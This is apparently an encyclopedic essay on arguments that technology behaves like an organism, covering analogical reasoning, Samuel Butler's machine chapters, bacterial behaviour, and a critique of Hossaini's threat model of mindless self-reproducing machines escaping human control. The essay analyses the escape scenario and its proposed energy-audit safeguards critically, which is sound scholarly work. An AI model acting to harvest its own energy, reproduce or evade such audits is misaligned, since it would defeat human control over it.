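# Arguments that technology behaves like a living organism

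## What the comparison with organisms claims

Writers have compared technology to a living thing since at least the 1860s, when the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines as a new kind of life. Some compare a single machine to an organism, others a whole line of machines, and others all the world's equipment and infrastructure together. One version starts from bacteria, which break down a dead animal, multiply, and change the soil around them. On the usual view, they do this without feeling or intending anything. According to this argument, a technological system could likewise sustain itself, spread, and reshape its surroundings without any mind directing it.

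On this argument, a machine could act for itself without having a mind, since bacteria spread on their own and, on the usual view, have no minds either. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that machines could escape human control before they become cleverer than people, which is when they are commonly feared to do so. He points out that evolution produced creatures that act for themselves long before it produced intelligent ones. A fairly stupid machine that could make its own replacements might therefore do widespread harm, as smallpox and zebra mussels have done. He grants that present systems pursue only the goals that people assign to them.

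### How an argument from analogy works

This is an argument from analogy, which infers that two things that share some properties probably share another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, S has a further feature Q, and so T also has Q or something like it. Here the source is the bacterium, the target is technology, and Q is the capacity to persist and spread. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, so the argument doesn't require a data centre to look like a microbe.

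The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the standard way to lay out such an argument in a 1966 book, which borrowed some of its terms from John Maynard Keynes. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, repeats her simplest example, in which somebody wonders whether there are humans on the Moon. The known similarities, such as the spherical shape of both the Earth and the Moon, make up the positive analogy. The Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none, so this belongs to the negative analogy, which covers the known differences. The Earth has humans, but nobody has yet checked whether the Moon does. That open question is the neutral analogy, which the argument is meant to settle.

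In this case the argument fails because humans need air. The Moon's lack of an atmosphere is a disanalogy, a difference that bears on the conclusion. The Moon also has a different name from the Earth, but that difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

A similarity between technology and organisms supports these arguments only if it is relevant to their conclusions, so counting similarities against differences is the wrong way to judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to think that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

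Hesse required the shared properties in an analogy to be causes of the property being inferred. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. The inference was good because a drug's structure strongly affects what it does in the body.

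Hesse's condition is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and reasonably guessed a thirteenth (attraction to metal points) without knowing of any causal link between it and the other twelve. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, so the conclusion still has to be checked by observation. The philosopher John Norton gives the example of whales in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Whales live underwater like fish, and living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but whales have none.

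A bacterium spreads because it takes in energy, builds its own parts and divides. Its lack of a mind can't be the cause, since gravel has no mind either and doesn't multiply. The mindlessness that technology shares with bacteria therefore removes one objection to the conclusion but doesn't support it. Support would have to come from evidence that some technology has these working properties, which requires studying machines rather than bacteria.

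### Sentience, agency and organism

Much of the disagreement comes from writers using a few words differently. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as feeling pain. Agency, broadly defined, is the capacity to act on the surroundings in pursuit of a goal, with or without sentience. Hossaini uses a narrower definition, on which an agent makes independent and self-interested decisions. Replying directly to him in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) require an agent to maintain itself and to change its environment to its own benefit. They conclude that only cells have even the minimal form of agency, and that any agency a machine seems to have comes from the people who built it. So narrow a definition nearly settles the question in advance, whereas the broad one counts a chess program as an agent and leaves open whether it is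 anything like a bacterium.

Some also dispute the usual view that bacteria aren't sentient. Soto and Sonnenschein list sentience among the salient characteristics of organisms. Pamela Lyon makes the related claim that the chemical signalling of bacteria is a form of cognition. *Do bacteria think*, a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, objects that she is mistaking "ant baseball for real baseball". If bacteria had experiences, they would be a poor example of mindless action. Smallpox could then serve as the example instead, since it is a virus and, by the test Hossaini applies to viruses, isn't alive.

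An organism is a bounded living individual that maintains itself and belongs to a reproducing lineage. This definition excludes a forest, which has no clear boundary, and a virus outside a cell, which does nothing to maintain itself. It also excludes a flame, the usual difficult case because it feeds itself and spreads. As Soto and Sonnenschein point out, flames arise spontaneously, whereas every organism comes from an earlier organism.

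### Two senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" causes the most trouble. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed how artificial life researchers used it and sorted the uses into two families, behavioral and constitutive.

The behavioral family corresponds to operational autonomy, which means running without step-by-step human direction. This standard can be very low. Froese and colleagues quote one author who grouped humans with thermostats as agents whose overriding concern is what to do next. Roboticists now tend to require more. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct external guidance. They have in mind robots that meet situations nobody specified beforehand, such as self-driving cars. They contrast these with production-line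 robots, whose surroundings engineers arrange to prevent surprises and whose human supervisors step in when something unexpected happens.

A system has biological autonomy when it produces and maintains itself by its own activity, as a living cell does. Theorists in this tradition call the underlying organisation autopoiesis. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes the cell as a "fluid machine" that, as part of its operation, keeps replacing its own decaying components. A car engine, by contrast, does not make new pistons while it runs. Froese and colleagues note that if autonomy means self-constitution, all current robots lack it, however well they find their way around a room. They also note a dispute about whether autonomy comes in degrees. On the strict view, a system either produces itself or doesn't, but some theorists prefer to grade systems by how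 much they contribute to their own persistence.

Philosophers use "autonomous" in a third sense, which *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces to Kant. In this sense, a moral agent is autonomous when it determines the principles of its own actions. Bacteria don't do this, so the comparison doesn't use this sense.

A thermostat, a welding robot and a bacterium show how far apart the operational and biological senses lie.

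| | Thermostat | Factory welding robot | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without step-by-step direction? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copes with surprises? | Hardly | Hardly; engineers keep them out | Within limits |
| Where does its goal come from? | The occupant of the room | The engineers | Its own upkeep |
| Who replaces worn parts? | A repairer | A maintenance crew | The cell itself |

An argument can look sound only because the word "autonomous" changes meaning partway through. Suppose somebody argues that bacteria are autonomous and keep themselves alive and multiply, that the welding robot is autonomous too, and that the robot or some descendant of it can therefore be expected to keep itself going and multiply. If "autonomous" means operational autonomy, bacteria and the robot both have it, but running unsupervised isn't what keeps bacteria alive. The thermostat also runs unsupervised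 for years, and it never reproduces. If the word means biological autonomy, it is relevant to how bacteria survive and multiply, but the robot doesn't have it.

Hossaini himself makes a milder version of this slide. He takes his definition of an autonomous agent from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, and it requires a system both to capture energy and to reproduce. But he uses his key word, "autocatalyze", to mean at one point producing the compounds that a metabolism needs, at another producing replacements, and in his proposal for regulation seeking energy directly from the environment. A solar-powered robot that moved itself into the sun would autocatalyze in the last sense even if it couldn't make any of its own parts.

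Sceptics can also infer too much from the comparison. No machine maintains itself as a cell does, but that doesn't mean that machines act only when somebody directs them, or that they are safe. Soto and Sonnenschein deny that artificial intelligence is likely to develop its own agency, but they still think it might do serious harm, for which they hold its designers and users responsible.

### What exactly resembles an organism?

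The comparison is also confusing because "technology" can mean a single machine or program, a population of copies, or the whole technological system. Evidence about one of these seldom applies to another.

Feyles (2022) explains in *Two Problems of the Biological Philosophy of Technology* that when the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon compared technology with organisms, he was thinking of the single technical object. A hammer's handle can serve as the handle of an axe, but a part from a highly developed engine works only in that engine, much as a lion's tooth makes sense only in a lion. The resemblance is real, but it concerns how the parts of one thing fit together and has no bearing on whether engines reproduce.

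The archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan compared lineages of tools to lineages of organisms. When he arranged tools by period, he found that each form looked like the offspring of the one before it. The comparison applies to a succession of tools, not to any single tool. Feyles stresses that Leroi-Gourhan himself saw a limit to the comparison, because people always make tools intentionally.

Populations also behave in ways that their members don't. One zebra mussel is harmless, but large numbers of them cause damage. Similarly, no single copy of a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) repairs itself, yet the population of copies can survive for years while technicians clean one computer after another.

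The largest scale of comparison is technology as a whole, including power grids, factories and mines and the people who run them. An organism isn't obviously the right comparison at this scale, and an ecosystem might be closer. Soto and Sonnenschein hold that ecosystems have no agency even though they are full of organisms that do. If they are right, a system doesn't necessarily act just because it contains things that act. Persistence is also easy to establish at this scale, since the power grid repairs itself if the repair crews count as part of it.

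Hossaini covers all of these scales in a few pages. He begins with one crude robot that learned to avoid obstacles, goes on to a "collective of machines" that reproduces, and ends by asking whether the internet could be a primordial soup. That last comparison treats the internet as an environment in which organisms might appear, rather than as an organism.

### Possible, likely, or already happening

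People also use the comparison for different purposes, some of which need much more evidence than others. Showing that something is possible needs the least. The bacterium is enough to refute the claim that a mindless thing can only be a passive tool, and using it as a counterexample barely requires an analogy. Showing that a *machine* could do what bacteria do requires somewhat more, because there must be some reason to think that the working properties of a cell could exist in metal and code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many respectable analogies are meant only to show that an idea is worth taking seriously, not that it is probable.

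Anyone who predicts that technology will start to sustain and spread itself also needs reasons to think that people will build machines with the right properties, or that such machines will arise by accident, and that nothing will stop them. We can learn little about this from cells, because it depends on costs, engineering, and what owners and governments will tolerate.

The comparison is hardest to defend as an explanation. The claim that technology already spreads as organisms do, and that this is why there is so much of it, is a claim about causes. It has to explain the spread of technology better than the ordinary but strong alternative that people buy, copy and repair the things they find useful. A correct prediction isn't enough, because it can come true for the wrong reason. Someone who forecast in 1995 that mobile phones would multiply like bacteria would have been right about the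 numbers but could still have been wrong about the cause.

Darwin kept these purposes apart. In an 1860 letter, he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what he knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable only in "some very slight degree". He thought the deciding test was whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts.

Hossaini is less careful to separate what is likely from what is possible. He calls machine agency the "more plausible and proximate threat", but most of his argument shows only that it could happen. He says nobody knows whether such agents already live in the world's networks, and he proposes to find out by auditing the energy use of digital systems and looking for unexplained flows.

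## Samuel Butler's case that machines are a form of life

Samuel Butler (1835–1902), a Cambridge graduate, sailed to New Zealand in 1859 and took up sheep farming. He read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler wrote that a "mechanical kingdom" had grown up after the vegetable and animal ones, and he traced its descent from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern. He thought usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shaped plants and animals. He saw the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ, left over from a broad, flat base that kept the hot bowl of early pipes from marking the table. He predicted that machines would come to rule the earth and called for all of them to be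 destroyed.

Butler recalled in a 1901 preface to *Erewhon* that he had enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865. He then rewrote it again for the novel, which first appeared in 1872. Erewhon is an imaginary country whose people were persuaded to destroy most of their machinery by a treatise, which the narrator translates. The arguments therefore come from an invented Erewhonian, and Butler thought much less of them than his character did.

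### Consciousness from lifeless matter

The treatise in the chapter *The Book of the Machines* opens with the earth as a hot ball with a slowly cooling crust. An observer at that time who knew no science would have been certain that nothing conscious could ever develop there, and would have been wrong. The treatise concludes that the fact that machines have little consciousness now does not guarantee that they won't have more later. It adds that molluscs don't have much consciousness either, and that machines have changed far faster than animals ever did.

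The cinder argument fairly answers anyone who claims that unconscious matter can never give rise to consciousness. But the cinder also turned into granite, and nobody expects granite to become conscious. The writer needs a reason to single out machines, and the one he gives is how fast they improve. His example is the watch, which developed from the bulky clocks of earlier centuries. But watches could keep getting smaller and finer forever without coming any closer to having experiences.

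Later in the chapter he restates the case as a dilemma. Either many actions that people call mechanical involve some consciousness, in which case the higher machines already have the germs of it, or humans descend from things that had none, in which case conscious machines could descend from existing ones in the same way. He admits one obstacle, that machines seem to have no reproductive system. This is a large obstacle, because our unconscious ancestors came to have conscious descendants by reproducing over a vast number of generations and passing on their differences. Unless machines do something equivalent, human ancestry is no guide to whether they will become conscious.

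### The potato in the cellar

Before he reaches that dilemma, the treatise writer describes two plants. One is an insect-eating plant that closes on a fly but not on a raindrop or a bit of stick. The other is a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots along the floor, up the wall and out of the window towards the light, using any earth it meets on the way. The potato, he says, has "a certain low cunning". He anticipates the objection that this is only light and heat acting on chemicals, and asks whether human sensation is anything more.

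Butler's character suspects that the potato has feelings, but of a kind we can't sympathise with, partly because it makes no noise when we boil it. People who argue from bacteria today assume instead that their example has no experiences. Either way, behaviour that serves a creature's interests isn't good evidence of a mind like ours, and modern experiments on bacteria support this far better than Butler's anecdote about a potato in a cellar.

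The potato comparison works less well for engines. In the last of the machine chapters, *The Machines*, the writer points out that a steam engine oils itself and has a governor that cuts the supply of steam when it runs too fast. He also speaks of the engine's "wants". But a potato that never reaches the light uses up its stored food and dies, while an engine without coal only stops. With a little care it will start again years later, and it is hard to say what it has lost in the meantime. The governor does keep the engine from running so fast that it breaks apart, but it is there because the owner wanted a steady engine.

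Butler gives more weight to feeding. A plough or a spade gets its power from the food eaten by the man or horse that works it, while a steam engine takes in and burns its own fuel. He calls this a great step towards life, but it is a smaller step than it looks, because food gives an animal material for its body as well as power, and coal never becomes part of the engine.

The treatise writer answers the objection that an engine has no will of its own by arguing that its driver has none either. The driver stops where his employers have told him to stop, and he works for food and warmth much as the engine works for coal. On this view, everything a person does is as inevitable as a dead leaf falling in the wind. That may be true, but it also puts the leaf on a level with the driver, and nobody thinks the leaf is a new form of life.

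### The clover and the bee

The case depends on reproduction, as the dilemma about consciousness already showed. The treatise writer grants that nobody will ever see two steam engines with their young playing about the door of the shed. But he argues in the middle chapter, also called *The Machines*, that a reproductive system is simply a system for reproduction, and that nearly every machine has been produced with the help of other machines. To the objection that people make them do it, he answers that red clover can't set seed without the humble bee (the bumblebee), yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. He considers the bee part of that system, and argues that people can be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

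Many organisms need another species to breed, so it doesn't follow that machines can't reproduce just because they need human help.

The trouble with Butler's comparison to the bee and the clover is that the bee does so little. It descends from other bees and only carries pollen from one clover flower to another. Both the pollen and the egg cell it fertilises come from clover plants, and together they determine what the seed will grow into. The seed then builds the new plant out of soil, air and water.

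In an engine factory it is much harder to find anything that does the clover's part. An older engine of the same model doesn't, since it may be two hundred miles away when the new one is built. The lathes that cut the pistons don't either, because they can cut a piston to any design and pass on nothing of their own form. The best candidates are the drawings and the casting patterns, the models a foundry uses to shape its moulds. If an engineer changes a measurement on the drawing, every later engine has the change. A worn pattern will even pass the same flaw to every cylinder cast from it without anyone deciding that it should, which is a real kind of inheritance. But a drawing can't build an engine the way a seed builds a plant. People have to make, read and correct the drawing and put the engine together, so they do the bee's job and most of the clover's.

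The American botanist Asa Gray had come close to raising this difficulty three years before Butler's letter. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Tim Taylor's online book on self-replicating machines, quotes Gray's 1860 review of Darwin, which compares the improvement of boats with the origin of species. "If boats could engender", Gray wrote, their variations would pass to their offspring like those of cattle. Because boats can't reproduce, a better rudder on one boat appears on another only if a boatbuilder copies it.

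Butler's treatise writer considers the objection that no thimble ever made a thimble, and replies that a butterfly doesn't directly make a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, then a butterfly. But a thimble doesn't start any series of stages that leads to another thimble.

The reply works better for steam engines. An engine can drive the lathes that cut the parts of the next engine, and lathes can cut parts for other lathes. The treatise writer says that a complicated machine is really "a city or society" whose parts each have their own special breeders, and that we go wrong by treating it as one thing. He compares these breeders to the few fertile members of an ant colony. The comparison is loose, because sterile ants are close relatives of the fertile ones, while an engine inherits nothing from a lathe. Still, one machine shop could equip another,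 so machinery as a whole would descend from machinery of its own kind. This is the best form of Butler's argument, but it works only if engineers and machinists take part in the reproduction. The mathematician John von Neumann later studied what a machine would need to copy itself without them.

Bees can help clover reproduce only while some clover plant or seed survives, whereas people can build steam engines even when none exist. If every engine were scrapped, people who had the drawings, or who remembered how engines work, could build more, just as the first was built without an engine to copy. Butler partly acknowledges this. To show how helpless people would be without machines, his treatise writer imagines the annihilation of every machine on earth, but has to add that people also lose all knowledge of mechanical laws, "so that he could make no more machines". Otherwise they would start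 again. Much of what a steam engine inherits is therefore kept in human memory and on paper, while nothing clover inherits is kept there. The analogy shows that something can need help to reproduce and still have a reproductive system, but it doesn't show that machines have one, and even the treatise writer claims only "the germ" of one for them.

### Who serves whom

Butler also argues from human dependence on machines, which doesn't require machines to reproduce. The treatise writer claims that machines could go from servants to masters by steps too small to notice, in answer to the objection that they will always be servants because any machine that stops being useful dies out. Without machines, machine-made food and the knowledge to make more, he says, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. He lists the stokers, miners, coal merchants and sailors who spend their lives keeping engines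 fuelled, and wonders whether more people now tend machines than tend other people. People can't easily stop, because those who use better machinery prosper while the rest fall behind, so they end up carrying on the struggle for existence on the machines' behalf.

The point about competition is a good one, but it would hold even if machines were not alive. A mill owner who refuses to buy new looms loses business to one who buys them. Dependence by itself is also weak evidence that machines rule us. The treatise writer says that civilisation needs machines almost as much as animals need air, but animals depend on air without being ruled by it.

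In 1863 Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, kindly treated and probably better off. Yet in the same letter he says that human use decides which machines last, which would make the machines the livestock. Farmers also serve their cows by getting up early to milk them, as a defender of Butler might point out, but his examples establish little more than that people and machines serve each other. Kevin Kelly, a much later American writer, extended the dependence argument to technology as a whole.

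### Machines as detachable limbs

Butler also argued the opposite case. The Press printed his essay *Lucubratio Ebria* on 29 July 1865, after he had gone back to England. In the essay, he said that "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, had been mistaken to treat machines as separate beings. He now described machines as extra limbs that people add to their bodies on purpose and can put down again. In *Erewhon*, the only serious reply to the treatise takes the same view. It says that a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm, with the shaft as an additional bone and the iron plate as a new kind of hand. It also says that his pocketbook holds part of his memory, and that a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

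The limb view easily explains why engines come from people rather than from other engines, a fact that was a serious problem for the clover argument. Hands don't produce other hands, so if an engine is a limb, we shouldn't expect it to come from another engine. Evolution can still apply, but to people and their tools together. Butler wrote in the essay, "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship".

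It's less clear whose limbs machines are, since a machine, unlike an arm, belongs to whoever can pay for it. Butler noticed this and joked that the Rothschilds were the most astonishing organisms the world had ever seen. But a man who shovels coal into an engine all day hasn't gained a limb. The engine is a limb of the railway's shareholders, and he is very nearly one too. This is a problem for the treatise, because what its writer calls bondage to machines may well be ordinary work for the people who own them.

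A machine's ability to run unsupervised can't settle whether it is a creature or part of one. An umbrella does nothing until somebody opens it, but a steam engine with a governor corrects its own speed without anyone's attention. One might object that such an engine can't be a limb, since limbs don't act by themselves. But a heart also beats without conscious control, and nobody considers it a separate animal.

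In the novel, the writer who argues that machines are extra human limbs loses the debate, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They agree on that figure after years of arguing over a mangle popular with washerwomen. Butler later said that he had believed the limb view more than the view that machines are a form of life. He said he gave it only a couple of pages because he had lost his copy of what he had written about it and because the other view was more amusing.

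### What Butler said he meant

Some reviewers in 1872 took the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin, meant to ridicule evolution by arguing that if species evolve, steam engines must too. Butler was alarmed and wrote to Darwin on 11 May to deny it. He called his theory about machines "obviously absurd" and said that he had first worked it out for fun, then put it in the novel to show how plausible an absurd idea becomes with "a little ingenuity and distortion". His target was the *Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler. According to the editors' notes to the letter, Joseph Butler compared God's government in the Bible with the principles visible in nature, and argued from the likeness that God had created both. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler again denied any wish to laugh at Darwin. He described the machine chapters as an example of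 "the specious misuse of analogy" and was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book they were aimed at, though he still didn't name it.

Butler's denial may not have been entirely sincere. He admired Darwin and didn't want to offend him, and he had returned to the idea several times in nine years, which suggests it was more than a joke. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it.

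Whether Butler was joking doesn't determine whether his arguments are good, but his letter suggests where to look for the distortion, and the clover passage is a likely place. There he defines a reproductive system as any system for reproduction, so broadly that a pin factory has one, before using the bee to answer the objection that people do the work.

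## Acting on the world without sentience

Butler's treatise writer suspected that a potato growing towards a cellar window had some kind of feeling. Bacteria are a better test of whether activity requires feeling, because biologists can now explain much of bacterial behaviour molecule by molecule.

### How bacteria break down dead matter

Most dead organic matter consists of polymers, which are long chains of small repeating units. Polymers such as the cellulose in a leaf and the chitin in a beetle's shell are far too big for a bacterium to absorb. *Linking lifestyle and foraging strategies of marine bacteria* gives the limit for direct uptake as about 600 daltons, roughly the weight of three linked glucose units, while a cellulose chain can have thousands of these units.

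The bacterium therefore has to digest its food before taking it in. It makes enzymes, proteins that speed up specific chemical reactions, and either releases them or holds them on its outer surface. When an enzyme meets a chain that fits it, it cuts the chain into small pieces. Some of these drift to the cell, which absorbs them. The cell burns some of this carbon to maintain itself, uses some to make more enzymes, and grows with the rest. When it is big enough, it divides into two cells that both make enzymes.

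Some enzymes snip single units off the ends of a chain, while others cut it at random points. Guseva, Mohrlok and colleagues (2024), in *Bacteria face trade-offs in the decomposition of complex biopolymers*, modelled both on chains 200 units long. The end-cutters released single units at a steady rate. The random cutters released very few at first, but sped up and finished the whole supply sooner. Bacteria that made both in the right proportion could live in a wider range of conditions than bacteria that made only one, because every random cut gives the end-cutters another chain to work on. Each enzyme only cuts whatever fits it, even though the combined result looks like teamwork.

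*Selfish bacteria take up polysaccharides under deep ocean pressure* (Lloyd, Pareigis and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways that bacteria feed. Scavengers live on pieces cut by other cells' enzymes. "Selfish" bacteria bind a long chain, cut it only partly, and pull the large fragments inside, losing little to their neighbours. The name refers to where the food goes and doesn't imply a motive.

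Soil microbes together release about 42 billion tonnes of carbon a year, according to estimates cited in *Global warming accelerates soil heterotrophic respiration* (Nissan, Alcolombri and colleagues, 2023). Human activity releases about 11 billion tonnes. The microbes' total includes carbon from fungi, and plants had already taken most of it out of the air. Still, without decomposers, dead plants would pile up and their nutrients would stay in them.

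### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre across, swims by rotating about six thin filaments. When the filaments turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curving path, called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured these movements with a microscope that automatically followed single cells (BioNumbers, *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium*). *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) gives the average run as about 1 second and the average tumble as about 0.1 second.

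The cell can't steer towards food. It can't even hold a straight course, because collisions with water molecules turn it by as much as 90 degrees within 10 seconds. But runs that happen to carry it towards a higher concentration of an attractive chemical last longer, while runs the other way keep their usual length. Over many runs, the cell therefore drifts towards the food.

This requires a kind of memory, because the cell compares the present with the recent past. Comparing its front with its back would make every direction seem good, since a swimming cell always picks up more molecules at its front. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back the comparison reaches. They fixed cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor spun the whole cell body. After a very short pulse of attractant, the cells spun anticlockwise more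 often than usual for about 1 second, then less often for about 3 seconds, and then returned to normal.

That response curve, K, predicts what the cell will do after any small change in concentration, c:

change in anticlockwise bias at time t ∝ ∫₀⁴ K(s) c(t − s) ds

Here s is the number of seconds into the past. K is positive for the most recent second and negative for the 3 seconds before it, and the two parts have equal areas, so a steady concentration gives zero however high it is. If the concentration stood at 100 units for 3 seconds and then averaged 102 over the last second, the result is positive and the run lasts longer.

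The cell's memory consists of chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the receptors at its surface. When an attractant binds to these receptors, a protein called CheA becomes less active and attaches fewer phosphate groups to another protein, CheY. CheY carrying phosphate makes the motors turn clockwise, which causes tumbling, so the cell tumbles less often when there is less of it. Meanwhile, two enzymes add or remove methyl groups, which gradually returns the system to its normal activity. The tags change more slowly than attractant binding does, so they hold a record of the last few seconds.

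Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network with reduced number of components*, removed these parts one at a time. Cells without CheA or CheY run continuously and never tumble, while cells without the protein that strips phosphate from CheY tumble most of the time. The researchers then selected the mutant strains for their ability to spread through soft agar, over 30 rounds of up to 16 hours each. Strains without the enzyme that adds the tags recovered to about half the spread of ordinary *E. coli*, drifting towards food by some other means that didn't need the short-term memory. Strains without CheA or CheY did not recover.

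In a 1974 experiment, Brown and Berg used an enzyme to produce an attractant throughout a liquid, so that its concentration rose everywhere at once. The cells made longer runs in every direction, even though no direction was better than any other. To lengthen its runs, a cell needs to register only a rise in concentration, which in nature usually means that food lies ahead.

Berg also describes a computer simulation built from these measurements. One number, which he jokingly called "happiness", set the chance that the simulated cell would tumble. The cell drifted up the gradient at about 8 per cent of its swimming speed, although no part of the program represented a destination. Its track on the screen looked to him like that of a bloodhound following a scent.

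### What the bacterium argument proves

These facts support the following argument.

1. Bacteria are not sentient.
2. Bacteria keep themselves going, change their surroundings on a large scale, and behave as if they had purposes.
3. Therefore something can do all of this without being sentient.
4. Therefore, even if technology is not sentient, that alone doesn't prevent it from doing the same.

If bacteria aren't sentient, they are a counterexample to the claim that only a creature with feelings could act on the world. But it doesn't follow that technology will act on the world, or even that it probably will. Similarly, fish show that an animal can breathe without lungs, but a horse without lungs would suffocate because it has no gills.

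Bacteria can act on the world without sentience because they metabolize and reproduce, and because a long evolution has fitted their parts to one another and to their surroundings. Berg notes, for example, that the cell's memory suits how long it swims between tumbles. If the cell averaged concentrations over much less than a second, random fluctuations would swamp the signal. If it averaged over much more, it would tumble several times before responding, and the information would be out of date.

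A robot vacuum cleaner runs for months, cleans the carpet and returns to its charger when its battery is low, much as a hungry animal looks for food. Its behavior seems somewhat purposeful, like a bacterium's. Unlike a bacterium, though, it can't feed, repair or reproduce itself. It gets nothing it can use from the dust it collects, and its electricity comes from a wall socket and its spare parts from a shop.

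### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more generally that useful, well-organised behaviour doesn't need a mind behind it. The title of his paper, *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), comes from a critic called MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought MacKenzie had described the theory fairly and that the theory was true. He credited Alan Turing with a similar discovery about computers, which can do arithmetic without understanding what arithmetic is.

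Dennett called this competence without comprehension. *Dennett's Project*, a review of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, gives his example of birds, which build nests to protect their young, though neither the bird nor natural selection has to represent that reason. Dennett put bacteria at the bottom of a ladder of creatures, among the "Darwinian" creatures, which solve problems without comprehension using abilities built in by natural selection. Above them are "Skinnerian" creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which can be conditioned by experience. Dennett's rule was to credit an animal with understanding only if its competence can't be explained otherwise. By that rule, *E. coli* does not count as understanding anything, because its receptors, tags and motors explain how it finds food.

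But comprehension isn't the same as sentience. In experiments by the psychologist Arthur Reber, people who were fully conscious learned to recognise strings of letters that followed hidden rules, although they couldn't say what the rules were. Dennett's bacteria therefore show that useful activity is possible without understanding. The bacterium argument needs an example of useful activity without sentience. Turing's case supports it better, because hardly anyone thinks that a pocket calculator feels anything.

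The calculator also shows that a machine can have one ability without having others. It does sums better than any person but can't find a new battery. Natural selection favoured every bacterial ability that helped the cell survive or reproduce, whereas engineers give a machine the abilities that somebody wants to use.

### Hossaini on agency before intelligence

Hossaini applies this line of thought to the risk from machines, disputing the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person would design still cleverer ones. Hossaini argues that intelligence doesn't in itself motivate anything to act. In his account, the motive comes from thermodynamics. Every physical structure tends to run down, and a cell lasts only as long as it takes in energy and rebuilds itself, so survival is its first goal. A computer works towards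 goals that people give it.

An organism can do a lot without reasoning. Bees can solve counting tasks without any concept of number by scanning the items with particular flight movements. A slime mould, a single-celled organism like a large amoeba, solved a notoriously difficult mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. Researchers have also built digital systems that solve these problems in similar ways.

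The digital versions weaken his case, though. Hossaini says that the behaviour of bees and slime moulds derives from their metabolism, but the digital bee can count without one. The researchers copied the bee's ability to count but not its need to stay alive, which Hossaini thinks is what makes something an agent.

We can't infer the order of events in technology from their order in evolution. Agency came long before intelligence in living things, but engineers have so far worked in the opposite order. They built machines that calculate and play chess without first building one that feeds itself and makes its own replacements.

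Hossaini still has a good conditional claim, that if a machine could seek out energy and reproduce, it could do great harm without being clever. He observes that "dumb bacteria kill more people than smart bombs", and he worries about the engineers developing self-fuelling systems. But he admits that nobody has a framework for judging whether machines could evolve as organisms did, so he can't estimate how likely the danger is.

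### Would his safeguards work?

Hossaini's main proposed safeguard is engineering standards that forbid autonomous systems from taking energy directly from their environment. He prefers this to teaching machines morality because engineers can measure energy, while people disagree about morality. If every agent needs a supply of energy, cutting off that supply should prevent agents from arising.

A ban on harvesting energy would catch the wrong machines. It would apply to a solar-powered weather buoy, which doesn't multiply, but not to a computer worm, which multiplies using the computer's electricity. It would also allow a digital equivalent of smallpox, Hossaini's own example. He says that viruses are inert outside cells and, unlike bacteria, can't process energy, yet smallpox killed people in enormous numbers.

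A rule restricting only machines that can both harvest energy and build their own replacements would make more sense. Hossaini's definition of an agent already requires both abilities, and the rule would not restrict the buoy. Stopping the worm would still require ordinary computer security.

Hossaini's energy audits would form part of a "Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet", modelled on the search for radio signals from aliens. An auditor would presumably compare the electricity that a group of computers used with what their known tasks should have needed. Even if no agents exist, the audits could be worth doing because they might expose stolen computing power. But Hossaini doesn't say how large a discrepancy would count as suspicious. A program that used one extra watt on each of a million laptops would draw a megawatt, and no single owner would notice. Even a large discrepancy could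 come from a fault, a thief or badly written software, so an auditor would need a further test, such as whether the unexplained activity copies itself to clean machines.

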